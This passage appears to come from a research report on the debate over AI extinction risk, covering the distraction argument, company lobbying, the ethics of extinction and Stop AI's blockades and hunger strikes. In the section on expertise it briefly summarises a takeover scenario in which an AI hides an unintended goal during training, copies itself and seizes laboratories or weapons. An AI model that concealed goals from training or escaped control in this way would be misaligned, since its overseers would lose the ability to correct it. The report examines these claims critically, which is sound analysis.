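Seymour also argues that the warnings are false, because a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers may describe it as having goals because this helps them predict its behaviour, but they are wrong to treat those goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

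This is a fair warning against careless language, but it is less reassuring than Seymour thinks. A chess program doesn't want to win the way a person does, yet it will still take your queen. If a system reliably behaves as if it were seeking resources, people in its way have the same problem whether or not its goals are real. The argument also doesn't apply to Remmelt Ellen's theory of substrate-needs convergence, which doesn't require machines to have goals.

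### Do they distract people from present harms?

Researchers have tested the distraction claim more directly than the others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

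Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another saw five about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw positive news about AI. The control group saw no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

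The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows their effect on ratings of present harms. A positive number means that people who saw the extinction headlines gave higher ratings. The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, and some would look significant by chance.

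| Rating of present harms | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact if they occur (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they occur (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
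| Their likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The critics would predict the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, because losing a job may seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of the world. But the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the effect disappeared in the larger Study 3. Five of the other six estimates are also too small or uncertain to mean much. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care much less about present harms.

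*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and concludes, too strongly, that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants can rate every danger nine out of ten, but newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time. The experiments also measured answers given soon after participants read five headlines, and years of coverage may have a quite different effect.

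Another odd result is that participants in Study 3 rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, though they reasonably thought a catastrophe less likely. Either a ten-point scale can't capture the difference between biased decisions and a global catastrophe, or many participants weren't really imagining a catastrophe.

Hoes qualified the finding when the University of Zurich announced the study, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that such discussion distracts individuals, but don't show how it affects institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

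The evidence about institutions is more mixed. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that extinction came up at the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, while the editors of *Nature* were urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". But extinction talk evidently didn't prevent the European Union from passing its AI Act in 2024, and much of that law deals with present uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

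Distraction is easier to find in particular conversations. Internet of Bugs' *AI Doomer Doublethink* gives an example from early 2026, when xAI's chatbot Grok was producing sexual images of people without their consent. The article says that in several stories and podcast episodes prompted by this and other AI problems, ControlAI's chief executive tried to turn the conversation to extinction. It says that whether he meant to suppress the other subject is unknown and doesn't matter, because the result is the same. The complaint about those interviews is reasonable, but a handful of them can't show how much attention the victims would otherwise have received.

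Intent matters more when the companies are the ones accused. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites agreements suggesting that OpenAI tried to restrict discussion of all kinds of harm, which would be strange for a company that wanted people to dwell on extinction. The paper also notes that companies openly discuss immediate harms that could damage their brands.

Critics who say that concern about extinction diverts money from present harms would need to show that donors would otherwise have spent it on those harms. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have given a great deal to AI safety, but they might not have funded research on biased hiring software instead. Critics are more likely to find such a diversion in a government research budget, because its managers do have to choose between subjects.

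Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI already causes real harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse by distracting people from it. Unlike Bender and Hanna, he also found something to like in Coxon's posts, because they let the public know what people inside the companies think.

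### Do they give the companies' experts too much authority?

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Bender has complained about how news coverage treats expertise. In Prospect's account, reporters listen in awe to people from the industry, whether boosters or doomers, and ignore outside critics or confine them to a "sceptics box". When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

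Marcus points out that Coxon's roughly three years at OpenAI and Anthropic let him reliably report what his colleagues believed, but don't qualify him to predict the end of humanity. Marcus thinks journalists too rarely make this distinction. Hubinger's 10% is likewise a personal judgement rather than a measurement.

Wallens (2026) goes further in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, arguing that the experts can't answer basic questions about how machines would kill everyone or what the early signs were. But many of them do have answers. Seymour rejects the usual answer but summarises it: a system acquires a goal its designers didn't intend, hides this during training, copies itself to other computers and takes control of laboratories or weapons. Researchers also point to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 as an early sign. Bender and her colleagues recommend an article by Eryk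 Salvaggio that disputes the claim that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". The experts' answers may be bad, but critics have to argue against them rather than deny that they exist.

Wallens also asks why the companies don't shut their systems down if they really expect extinction. She points out that asking for regulation or oversight is not the same as dismantling anything. Seymour answers that the companies use the risk as their justification, arguing that if conscientious people don't build superintelligence, worse people will. Internet of Bugs gives the rest of the argument, which is that no law could stop every country from building superintelligence, and nobody could check whether countries were obeying. Only another superintelligence could defend us from a hostile one, so "our side" must build one first, whatever harm it does on the way.

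That argument serves the companies very well, but it depends on the claim that nobody could enforce a ban, which ControlAI, PauseAI and MIRI reject. Internet of Bugs accuses ControlAI of in effect helping the race with China, yet ControlAI wants a ban. People who share a premise with the companies aren't responsible for every conclusion the companies draw from it.

The companies' lobbying is better evidence of what they want than their warnings are. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws it considered burdensome, arguing that such laws could help China, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. That summer, its president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political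 fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation.

Anthropic, by contrast, supported some regulation. Dario Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year federal block on state AI laws in June 2025, and in September the company endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

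OpenAI mostly argued from competition with China when it asked for lighter regulation, and the company that warns most about extinction supported more regulation than its rivals did. This record doesn't fit the simple claim that companies frighten the public so that they can write the rules. Bender's concern about expertise still applies, because each developer writes its own safety plan under SB 53, so the companies' staff decide much of what safety means. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 could reduce this power, but only if the companies can't choose or dismiss them.

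### Torres's different objection

Torres also thinks the debate about extinction misleads the public. In a series of newsletter posts called "Understanding the ASI Existential Risk Debate", Torres bases this criticism on their objection to a posthuman future, not on the claim that superintelligence is hype. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) warns that even an "aligned" superintelligence would probably end our species.

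On this view, the warnings are dangerous because they make alignment sound like the solution. Journalists then ask the companies whether they can align superintelligence in time, and forget to ask what they would align it with. Torres therefore lists seven questions that every reporter on the subject should be able to answer, starting with what TESCREAL means.

The advice is good even for reporters who reject the label. Torres's evidence includes Musk's description of humanity as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence, a startling belief for the owner of an AI company. But Torres also cites Amodei's prediction that superintelligence will soon let people upload their minds to computers. Someone can expect or even want this technology without wanting everybody else to die out. So "probably" seems too strong for companies whose leaders disagree about so much.

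Torres's position also conflicts with the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch. According to Torres, profit became important to the AI companies only after ChatGPT. If so, the founders' warnings were sincere. Torres has also never dismissed accidental extinction. Tangermann reported on Torres's *Washington Post* essay about it in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*. He described Torres as calling extinction possible, although his headline used the word "likely".

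### Does Stop AI escape the criticism?

Stop AI's organisers cite suicides, layoffs, surveillance and war alongside extinction, and they want the AI companies closed. This answers fairly well the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Covering all these subjects in one speech leaves less time for each, but the organisers don't ask people to ignore present harms until extinction has been prevented. Several of the group's demands, such as a ban on using AI for mass surveillance, would be worth considering even if AGI were impossible.

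Stop AI also doesn't fit Bender and Hanna's description of boosters and doomers as two sides of the same coin. It agrees with the boosters that AGI would be autonomous and powerful, but denies that AGI is inevitable or that careful management could make it beneficial. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* accuses AI insiders of wanting to move the discussion from whether to build the technology to how. It argues that they don't believe in a future in which people collectively decide not to permit the technology, which is the future Stop AI is campaigning for.

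Stop AI's answer to the other two charges is weaker. A group that wants to close a company can still advertise its product. When Stop AI says that OpenAI is close to building something that could kill everyone, an investor who ignores the danger may hear good news. The group also relies on the authority of the field it opposes when it cites Hinton and surveys of AI researchers. To the group's credit, its *Proposal* would bar anyone who profits from AI from working at the new regulator, so the companies' experts would at least have no formal power there.

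### Can someone who thinks AGI is hype support a ban?

A person can, without contradiction, want to ban something that doesn't work. Regulators ban fake cancer cures because the cures take people's money and keep them from getting real treatment. A critic might similarly want to stop the pursuit of AGI because it exploits workers, uses a great deal of energy and fills the internet with unreliable text.

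For critics who doubt that AI could cause extinction, the case for supporting a ban depends on what it would cover. A ban on superintelligence alone would seem useless to them, because they don't think superintelligence can be built. It might even do harm, because companies could go on selling their existing products while taking credit for their restraint. Stop AI, the most extreme of the campaigns, proposes to shut down every model as capable as GPT-4, so its proposal offers these critics the most, even though they reject its main argument.

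Sceptics would still have reasons to hesitate. By joining Stop AI, they would help to spread a claim they consider false, and they probably wouldn't qualify to work at the regulator that Stop AI proposes. A coalition with shared demands and separate reasons, such as the one behind the October walkout, avoids both problems. Bender and Hanna have shown little enthusiasm for such alliances. Their newsletter mocks "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions", and their podcast devoted an episode to Senator Sanders's "descent into doomerism", although his bill would harm the AI companies far more than ridicule has.

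Others on the left both fear AI and want to regulate it aggressively. Futrelle (2026) took the recent reports of AI's destructive power as a reason for both in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in *The Nation* two days before Seymour's article appeared in *Jacobin*.

Gebru would have a more practical reason to refuse, because Stop AI's eventual limit on computing would also end most of the small, specialised systems she recommends.

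## Why extinction would be bad if longtermism is rejected

Longtermists can explain why extinction would be bad by pointing to the enormous future humanity would lose. Someone who fears AI but rejects longtermism needs another explanation. The obvious one is that everyone alive would die, which is enough for many purposes. But the two explanations lead to different conclusions about how much risk to accept, how long to wait before building AGI, and whether anyone should ever build it.

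In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) imagines a superintelligence that kills everyone within a week, and compares possible answers to why this would be bad. The paper belongs to what Torres calls existential ethics, the study of whether human extinction would be good or bad, right or wrong. Torres doesn't endorse the scenario and is "quite skeptical" of the AI doomer stance, which is the clearest evidence that Torres, at least when writing the paper, was not a doomer.

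### Three views of extinction

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process in which the last people die, from Being Extinct, the state of the world afterwards. This is like the difference between dying and being dead. A person may dread a painful death without minding no longer existing, or may dread both.

Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them early against their will. They disagree about whether Being Extinct matters as well.

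People who hold an equivalence view think extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications. So does the philosopher Jan Narveson, who argues that we have no duty to keep humanity going, because there is nothing bad about people freely deciding not to have children. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that if extinction did not harm any living person's interests against their will, nobody would have grounds to reject a principle that allowed it.

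Further-loss theorists think the absence of humanity would be an additional loss. Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for this by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. If 8.2 billion people are alive, the smaller war kills about 8.1 billion and the larger one kills only 82 million more, so Parfit's ranking depends on everything that would have come later. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage likewise wrote in 2013 that billions of painful deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing" about extinction, although Singer seems to have since moved away from longtermism.

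Other further-loss theorists care less about the number of future people. Hans Jonas thought that humans were the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility, and that morality would therefore disappear with us. Günther Anders wrote that everyone who had ever lived would die a second time, because nobody would be left to remember them.

Pro-extinctionists think that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. He wants humanity to die out by having no more children, and opposes killing anyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement recommends the same method for the sake of the environment. Few pro-extinctionists advocate killing, but the Gaia Liberation Front urged small groups to exterminate humanity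 with engineered diseases.

Torres is not a pro-extinctionist but has some sympathy with the arguments for pro-extinctionism, and thinks suffering counts for more than happiness. Torres also sympathises with a further-loss view they call "humanism".

### Counting expected deaths

Suppose, for illustration, that building AGI has a 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 8.2 billion, or 820 million. In this example, either everyone dies or nobody does, but the expected number is still a reasonable measure of how serious the gamble is. On an equivalence view, it is reason enough to oppose building AGI unless AGI would bring the same people very large benefits.

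The next table compares this with the longtermist calculation, using Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ possible digital people.

| Reduction in extinction risk (illustrative) | Expected lives saved, counting 8.2 billion people | Expected lives saved, counting 10⁵⁸ future people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 820 million | 10⁵⁷ |
| One millionth of a percentage point | 82 | 10⁵⁰ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | Less than a billionth of one life | 10³⁸ |

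Preventing a 10% risk is worthwhile in both columns, so people can worry about AI without accepting longtermism, but they need evidence that the risk is substantial. A one-in-a-million risk would mean 8,200 expected deaths, which fairly modest medical benefits could outweigh. Unlike a longtermist, an equivalence theorist can't support drastic action against a risk far too small to measure. Torres's doubts about the doomer stance therefore weaken their own extinction argument for a ban, though Torres has other reasons to want one.

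The equivalence view has the advantage of not requiring any guesses about the distant future. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that people have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. He begins with a calculation by Bostrom that values reducing the risk by one millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives, even without counting digital people or space settlement. If Thorstad is right, the figures in the last column are much too high, but the 820 million doesn't change.

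The two views also differ on the value of survivors. If a bunker kept 10,000 people alive through a catastrophe, an equivalence theorist would count 10,000 lives saved, while Parfit would add the value of everyone descended from them. Someone who rejects longtermism therefore has much less reason to invest in bunkers and should put more effort into preventing the catastrophe.

### Delay and acceptable risk

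A longtermist can accept a long delay to AGI, but not giving it up forever. If humanity's future could last a billion years, waiting a century would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in ten million.

For an equivalence theorist, an empty galaxy harms nobody, so it is no reason to oppose even a permanent ban on superintelligence. But a ban would have another drawback, because people alive today would die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured.

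In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and notes that 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it is built and doesn't kill them, because it would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

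The result doesn't depend entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would still be 33%, and a gain of about four and a half years would offset a 10% risk. If only life expectancy counts, then, 820 million expected deaths are a strong reason against AGI but not a decisive one.

But the model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which Bostrom adds in a second model. Each year of waiting then reduces the risk at launch but lets more people die in the meantime. If *m₀* is the annual death rate before superintelligence, *m₁* the rate afterwards and *r* the rate at which the risk falls, his formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk reaches (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*). With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and a risk that falls by 10% a year, this comes to about 19%. A starting risk of 50% would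 justify waiting about nine years, but one of 10% would not justify waiting at all.

So rejecting longtermism can make a person more willing to gamble with AGI. Bostrom notes that even very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delays reduce existential risk. Torres would presumably dislike the conclusion that longtermism favours a longer pause than concern for the living might.

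An equivalence theorist can resist this conclusion, because an equivalence view is about what makes extinction bad and doesn't require anyone to maximise life expectancy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks AI companies should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. This is a convincing objection to the surgery analogy, since a surgeon who operated on a patient without asking would commit a crime, however good the odds. A contractualist could similarly say that people can reasonably reject a principle that lets a company gamble with their lives.

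Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept a substantial chance of dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom partly agrees, writing that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. When he adjusts his model for this caution, waits become longer but the overall pattern remains.

The numbers also depend on how much people value very long lives. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This would justify much longer waits, because the young would have a lot to lose and the old little to gain. Bostrom rejects the view, and cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life to spend the rest in excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives,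 but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone's life for another thousand years.

The best reply to Bostrom may be that AGI isn't the only route to better medicine. He agrees that treatments for ageing from specialised AI or ordinary research could make the best launch date considerably later. For example, if age-related decline were about to slow by 90%, a 50-year wait would involve fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would now. This favours the narrow systems that Gebru and Torres recommend.

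Bostrom says his analysis doesn't on its own support any policy, and he lists ways a pause could do harm, including that it might become a permanent ban. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he appears to have written that he wouldn't, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people. Haggstrom, who cares about future generations, finds this kind of disclaimer infuriating and thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chose to publish first.

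Bostrom's argument matters most for whether a ban should be permanent. An equivalence theorist can support a ban while the risk is high and the public hasn't agreed to take it. But if AGI became very safe and people wanted its medical benefits, preventing extinction would no longer be a good reason to forbid it. Stop AI would then have to rely on its other argument, that human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence.

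### Objections to equivalence views

Even if only suffering and early death count, an equivalence theorist can say that painless extinction would be bad because 8.2 billion people would lose the rest of their lives. Torres considers a superintelligence that kills everybody instantly and without warning. Followers of Epicurus, who held that death can't harm us because we are no longer there, would have trouble saying what was bad about this. Most people, though, would say that a man murdered in his sleep has lost the rest of his life. This reasoning also makes Bostrom's argument harder to dismiss, since people who die of cancer while waiting for a cure lose the rest of their lives too.

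Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* gives a reason to think that the deaths alone can't explain why extinction would be bad. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The important difference seems to be that others will outlive them. An equivalence theorist can reply that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone decades early and all at once. If each person lost 40 years on average, the total would be about 330 billion years of life. That loss would make the catastrophe terrible, but it doesn't explain why many people think the end of humanity would be a further loss.

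Voluntary extinction shows the disagreement most clearly. Suppose a superintelligence persuaded everyone, using good arguments and no coercion, to stop having children, and the last person died peacefully 120 years later. Torres thinks that if nobody suffered and no life ended early, nothing bad would have happened. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

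In practice, the last generation would probably suffer a good deal. Torres points to Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, whose hero is left alone in the world, and to Samuel Scheffler's argument that many people would lose interest in much of what they value if they knew humanity was about to end. Even Benatar thinks it might be right to create some new people to make the final years less miserable. Torres calls the claim that extinction would bring this additional suffering the "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis". An equivalence theorist who accepts it can say that extinction would usually be worse than the number of deaths alone would make it.

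It may also explain an apparent inconsistency in Torres's work. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres 2025) lists as one of the field's key concepts the idea that catastrophes that cause extinction differ from others "in kind, not just degree". Yet the Canadian paper, published a month earlier, says that equivalence theorists like Torres see only a difference of degree. The special despair of a last generation could make extinction feel like a different kind of event, but on an equivalence view that despair is still just more suffering.

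The thesis doesn't fully answer Sidgwick, because we can imagine a last generation that is perfectly content. Many people would still find it sad that nobody would ever again sing, tell a joke or fall in love, and they don't have to be longtermists to think so. Mogensen notes that some philosophers, including G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick, think we should conserve valuable things that already exist, and that humanity may be one of them. Someone who loves the Welsh language wants it to survive, but needn't want as many Welsh speakers as possible. Similarly, a person can want humanity to continue without caring whether it numbers ten billion or 10⁵⁸.

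This is technically a further-loss view, but it has few of the implications that Torres dislikes in longtermism. It doesn't make a tiny chance of a vast future outweigh the lives of everyone alive, and it doesn't give any reason to fill the galaxy with digital people. It is probably closer to what most people feel about extinction than a pure equivalence view is.

### The two meanings of "human extinction"

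So far, this report has used "extinction" to mean the end of *Homo sapiens*. Philosophers often use "humanity" more broadly. Finneron-Burns writes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers don't seem to agree on what the word means, and that many take for granted that humanity's extinction would be bad.

The disagreement matters for AI because some definitions of humanity could include machines. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligence. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for our species and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. If such digital descendants killed and replaced us, Greaves and MacAskill could still call the killing a horrible catastrophe, but by their definition it would not be human extinction.

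| Outcome | End of our species? | End of us and all our successors? |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and then stops working | Yes | Yes |
| AI kills everyone, and morally valuable digital beings live on | Yes | No |
| People freely stop having children, and digital beings take over | Yes | No |
| People and digital beings live side by side | No | No |

Two people who say they want to prevent human extinction can therefore want opposite things. In *Aeon*, Torres (2023) gives the example of the computer scientist Hans Moravec, who thought it would be a tragedy if our species simply died out but very good if machines replaced it. Somebody who adds up happiness across the universe could even count the second outcome in the table as a success. They would think the deaths of 8.2 billion people terrible, but outweighed by 10⁵⁸ good digital lives.

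Torres considers the second outcome as catastrophic as the first, because the people who die lose just as much and the happiness of the beings who replace them does not make up for that loss. For this reason, Torres calls some versions of transhumanism and longtermism pro-extinctionist, although their supporters would deny that humanity had died out.

The charge fits Moravec well but not everyone in those movements. Many transhumanists hope to become posthuman themselves and would not want to be murdered first. Bostrom's 2026 paper bases its case for superintelligence entirely on longer and healthier lives for people who already exist. Haggstrom finds the paper's conclusion abhorrent but acknowledges that Bostrom doesn't side with those who want AI to replace us.

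Torres's own view has more difficulty with the third outcome. If everyone freely chose to have no children and left the world to digital successors, nobody would suffer or die early, so an equivalence theorist would have no objection. Torres could reply that AI companies are unlikely to ask for everyone's consent, which is probably true, or could appeal to "humanism" and say that the loss of our species matters in itself. Only the second reply would rule out a peaceful replacement, and it requires Torres to give up the claim that Being Extinct doesn't matter. Stop AI's belief that human thought should stay at the forefront also goes beyond an equivalence view, since it would apply even if people willingly let machines take over and nobody was harmed.

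## Blockades, hunger strikes and the evidence on disruptive protest

PauseAI's members would accept most of Stop AI's reasons for wanting humanity to survive. The two groups disagree more about tactics. PauseAI requires its volunteers to obey the law, while Stop AI's members have sat in front of doors until police removed them. One of Stop AI's founders went on a 30-day hunger strike. These protests have been very hard on the people involved, and there is little evidence on whether they have brought a ban on AGI any closer.

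### Stop AI's main actions

The campaign of arrests began in October 2024 with a sit-in at the gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office. Ellen said at the time that Kirchner and Reichstadter meant to keep blocking the gate until a court held them in custody. Members soon faced criminal charges and kept protesting.

Stop AI protesters returned to OpenAI's headquarters on 22 February 2025. Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* says the group had announced that at least six people would risk arrest. According to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, Reichstadter locked the front door with a steel chain through its handles, while Kirchner told onlookers through a bullhorn that the company should not exist. OpenAI called 911. According to prosecutors, cited in IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*, police said the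 protesters could continue if they moved a short distance to the public pavement, but Kaufmyn and others refused. Fox LA reported that police arrested three people for trespassing.

The office was closed that Saturday, so the chain can't have interrupted much work, but it gave reporters something to film and led to Kaufmyn's prosecution.

Over the following months the group broadened its targets. In June 2025 Stop AI activists joined a demonstration in Palo Alto that another campaign group, Planet Over Profit, had organised against the data company Palantir. Critics accuse Palantir of building surveillance systems for deportations. *Protesters blockade Palantir’s offices calling for an end to ‘totalitarian police surveillance’* (Dodds, 2025) describes the Stop AI activists warning about a "coming machine apocalypse" in a crowd that had mostly come to protest over immigration and Gaza.

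In November 2025 Stop AI got far more publicity without a blockade, when an investigator for its members' legal defence walked on stage during a public conversation between Sam Altman and the basketball coach Steve Kerr and served Altman with a subpoena. The story made national news. Later that month Kirchner's expulsion and the threat attributed to him brought the group much less welcome attention. On 4 December police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI again, for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away.

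Stop AI held its last public event of 2025, a "Vigil for Humanity", at San Francisco City Hall. Morgan describes members holding lanterns and praying for everyone's protection, including the people who work at AI companies. The group returned to City Hall for its press conferences about Kaufmyn's trial in June 2026. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that members were turning from company executives to legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to persuade all the city's supervisors, especially board president Rafael Mandelman, whom she knew from her years at City College.

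She is right that a company can't ban its competitors' products. But San Francisco's supervisors can't impose a national ban either, so the most Stop AI could win from them is a local restriction or a symbolic vote.

Stop AI still used direct action after its turn to City Hall. On 17 November 2026, two days before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, members sang protest songs outside the company's headquarters, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026). On the day of the sale they blocked the entrance. Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, reports that police arrested four people at the request of the building's owner and gave them citations. A larger crowd had gathered earlier to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.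 Jacob Coxon was among the speakers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that more than 100 people attended.

| Date | What Stop AI did | People present | Arrests | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sat down at OpenAI's gate | A small group | Members faced charges | Prosecution |
| 22 February 2025 | Chained OpenAI's front doors | At least six planned to risk arrest | Three | OpenAI called the police and made no immediate comment |
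| 26 June 2025 | Joined a protest at Palantir in Palo Alto | 130–200, from several groups | None in Palo Alto | Palantir largely declined to comment |
| June 2026 | Held two press conferences at City Hall | About 20 at each | None reported | None reported |
| 17 November 2026 | Sang outside Anthropic | No published count | None reported | Anthropic did not immediately reply to KALW |
| 19 November 2026 | Blocked Anthropic's entrance | More than 100 at the wider protest | About four | The building's owner asked police to act |

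In two years, the companies have mostly responded to Stop AI through the police or not responded at all. The group's members have persisted, but there is no sign that a blockade has changed what a company builds.

### The hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) quotes his call for Anthropic's management, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions" and repair the harm they had already caused. According to Gazetteer SF, he specifically demanded that Dario Amodei meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to the technology's development.

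A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London with Denys Sheremet. In a statement posted as *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi said he was there to support Reichstadter and called on DeepMind's staff to do everything they could to stop the race to more powerful general AI. The San Francisco Standard describes a narrower request, that DeepMind halt if the other companies also paused.

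The newspaper attributes the same condition to Reichstadter, but his own words don't include it. He was asking Anthropic to stop regardless of what anyone else did. The difference matters because a company could promise a conditional halt without giving up anything until its competitors did the same.

Trazzi announced on 11 September that he had fainted and was ending his strike on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet planned to continue, and that weekend Reichstadter coached him on nutrition over a video call. Reichstadter ended his own strike at the end of the month, when he told people that his body was beginning to shut down. Amodei had not replied. Neither company responded publicly, according to Morgan, although *Business Insider*, *Futurism* and *The Verge* covered the protest.

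Reichstadter is the only striker known to have belonged to Stop AI, and his strike may not count as one of the group's actions. Morgan says he left the group in August, before the strike began, but Gazetteer SF describes the strike as the work of a member. Trazzi later led a separate campaign, Stop the AI Race.

Some people in effective altruism were sceptical from the start. A contributor to *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a hunger strike can either coerce its target or attract public attention. The contributor ruled out coercion, and thought the strike was unlikely to attract attention because AI safety was not about to become a major public issue. They expected it to reach mostly people who already agreed, and thought it might serve to show loyalty to other radicals.

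The prediction about coercion was right. The one about attention was too pessimistic, since several national publications covered the strike, and AI safety became a major public issue within a year. But the strikes probably had little to do with the growth in public concern, given how much else happened in that time.

The closest thing to a concession came from DeepMind. Financial Express reports that Stop the AI Race's website cites a January 2026 interview in which a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis about a collective pause and he answered "I think so". Trazzi had wanted him to take this sort of position, but the answer doesn't commit DeepMind to anything. It came four months after the strike, and there is no evidence that the strike prompted it.

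Another hunger strike began outside Anthropic in November 2026. Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old who opposes recursive self-improvement, planned his strike differently from Reichstadter's. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions, including a warning from Anthropic that AI might kill everyone, and promised to stop if any one of them was met. He told reporters that having to strike for more than 40 days would be "bad press for Anthropic", according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, and he urged Californians to ask Governor Gavin Newsom for a legislative session on the subject.

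Callender's demands are easier to meet than Reichstadter's. A company is unlikely to abandon its business to end one man's hunger strike, but it might conceivably publish a warning, especially when its own share prospectus already discusses the dangers of unsupervised self-improvement. That smaller concession would also achieve much less. By 2 December, the tenth day of Callender's strike, Anthropic had not met his demands.

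### Why activists seek arrest

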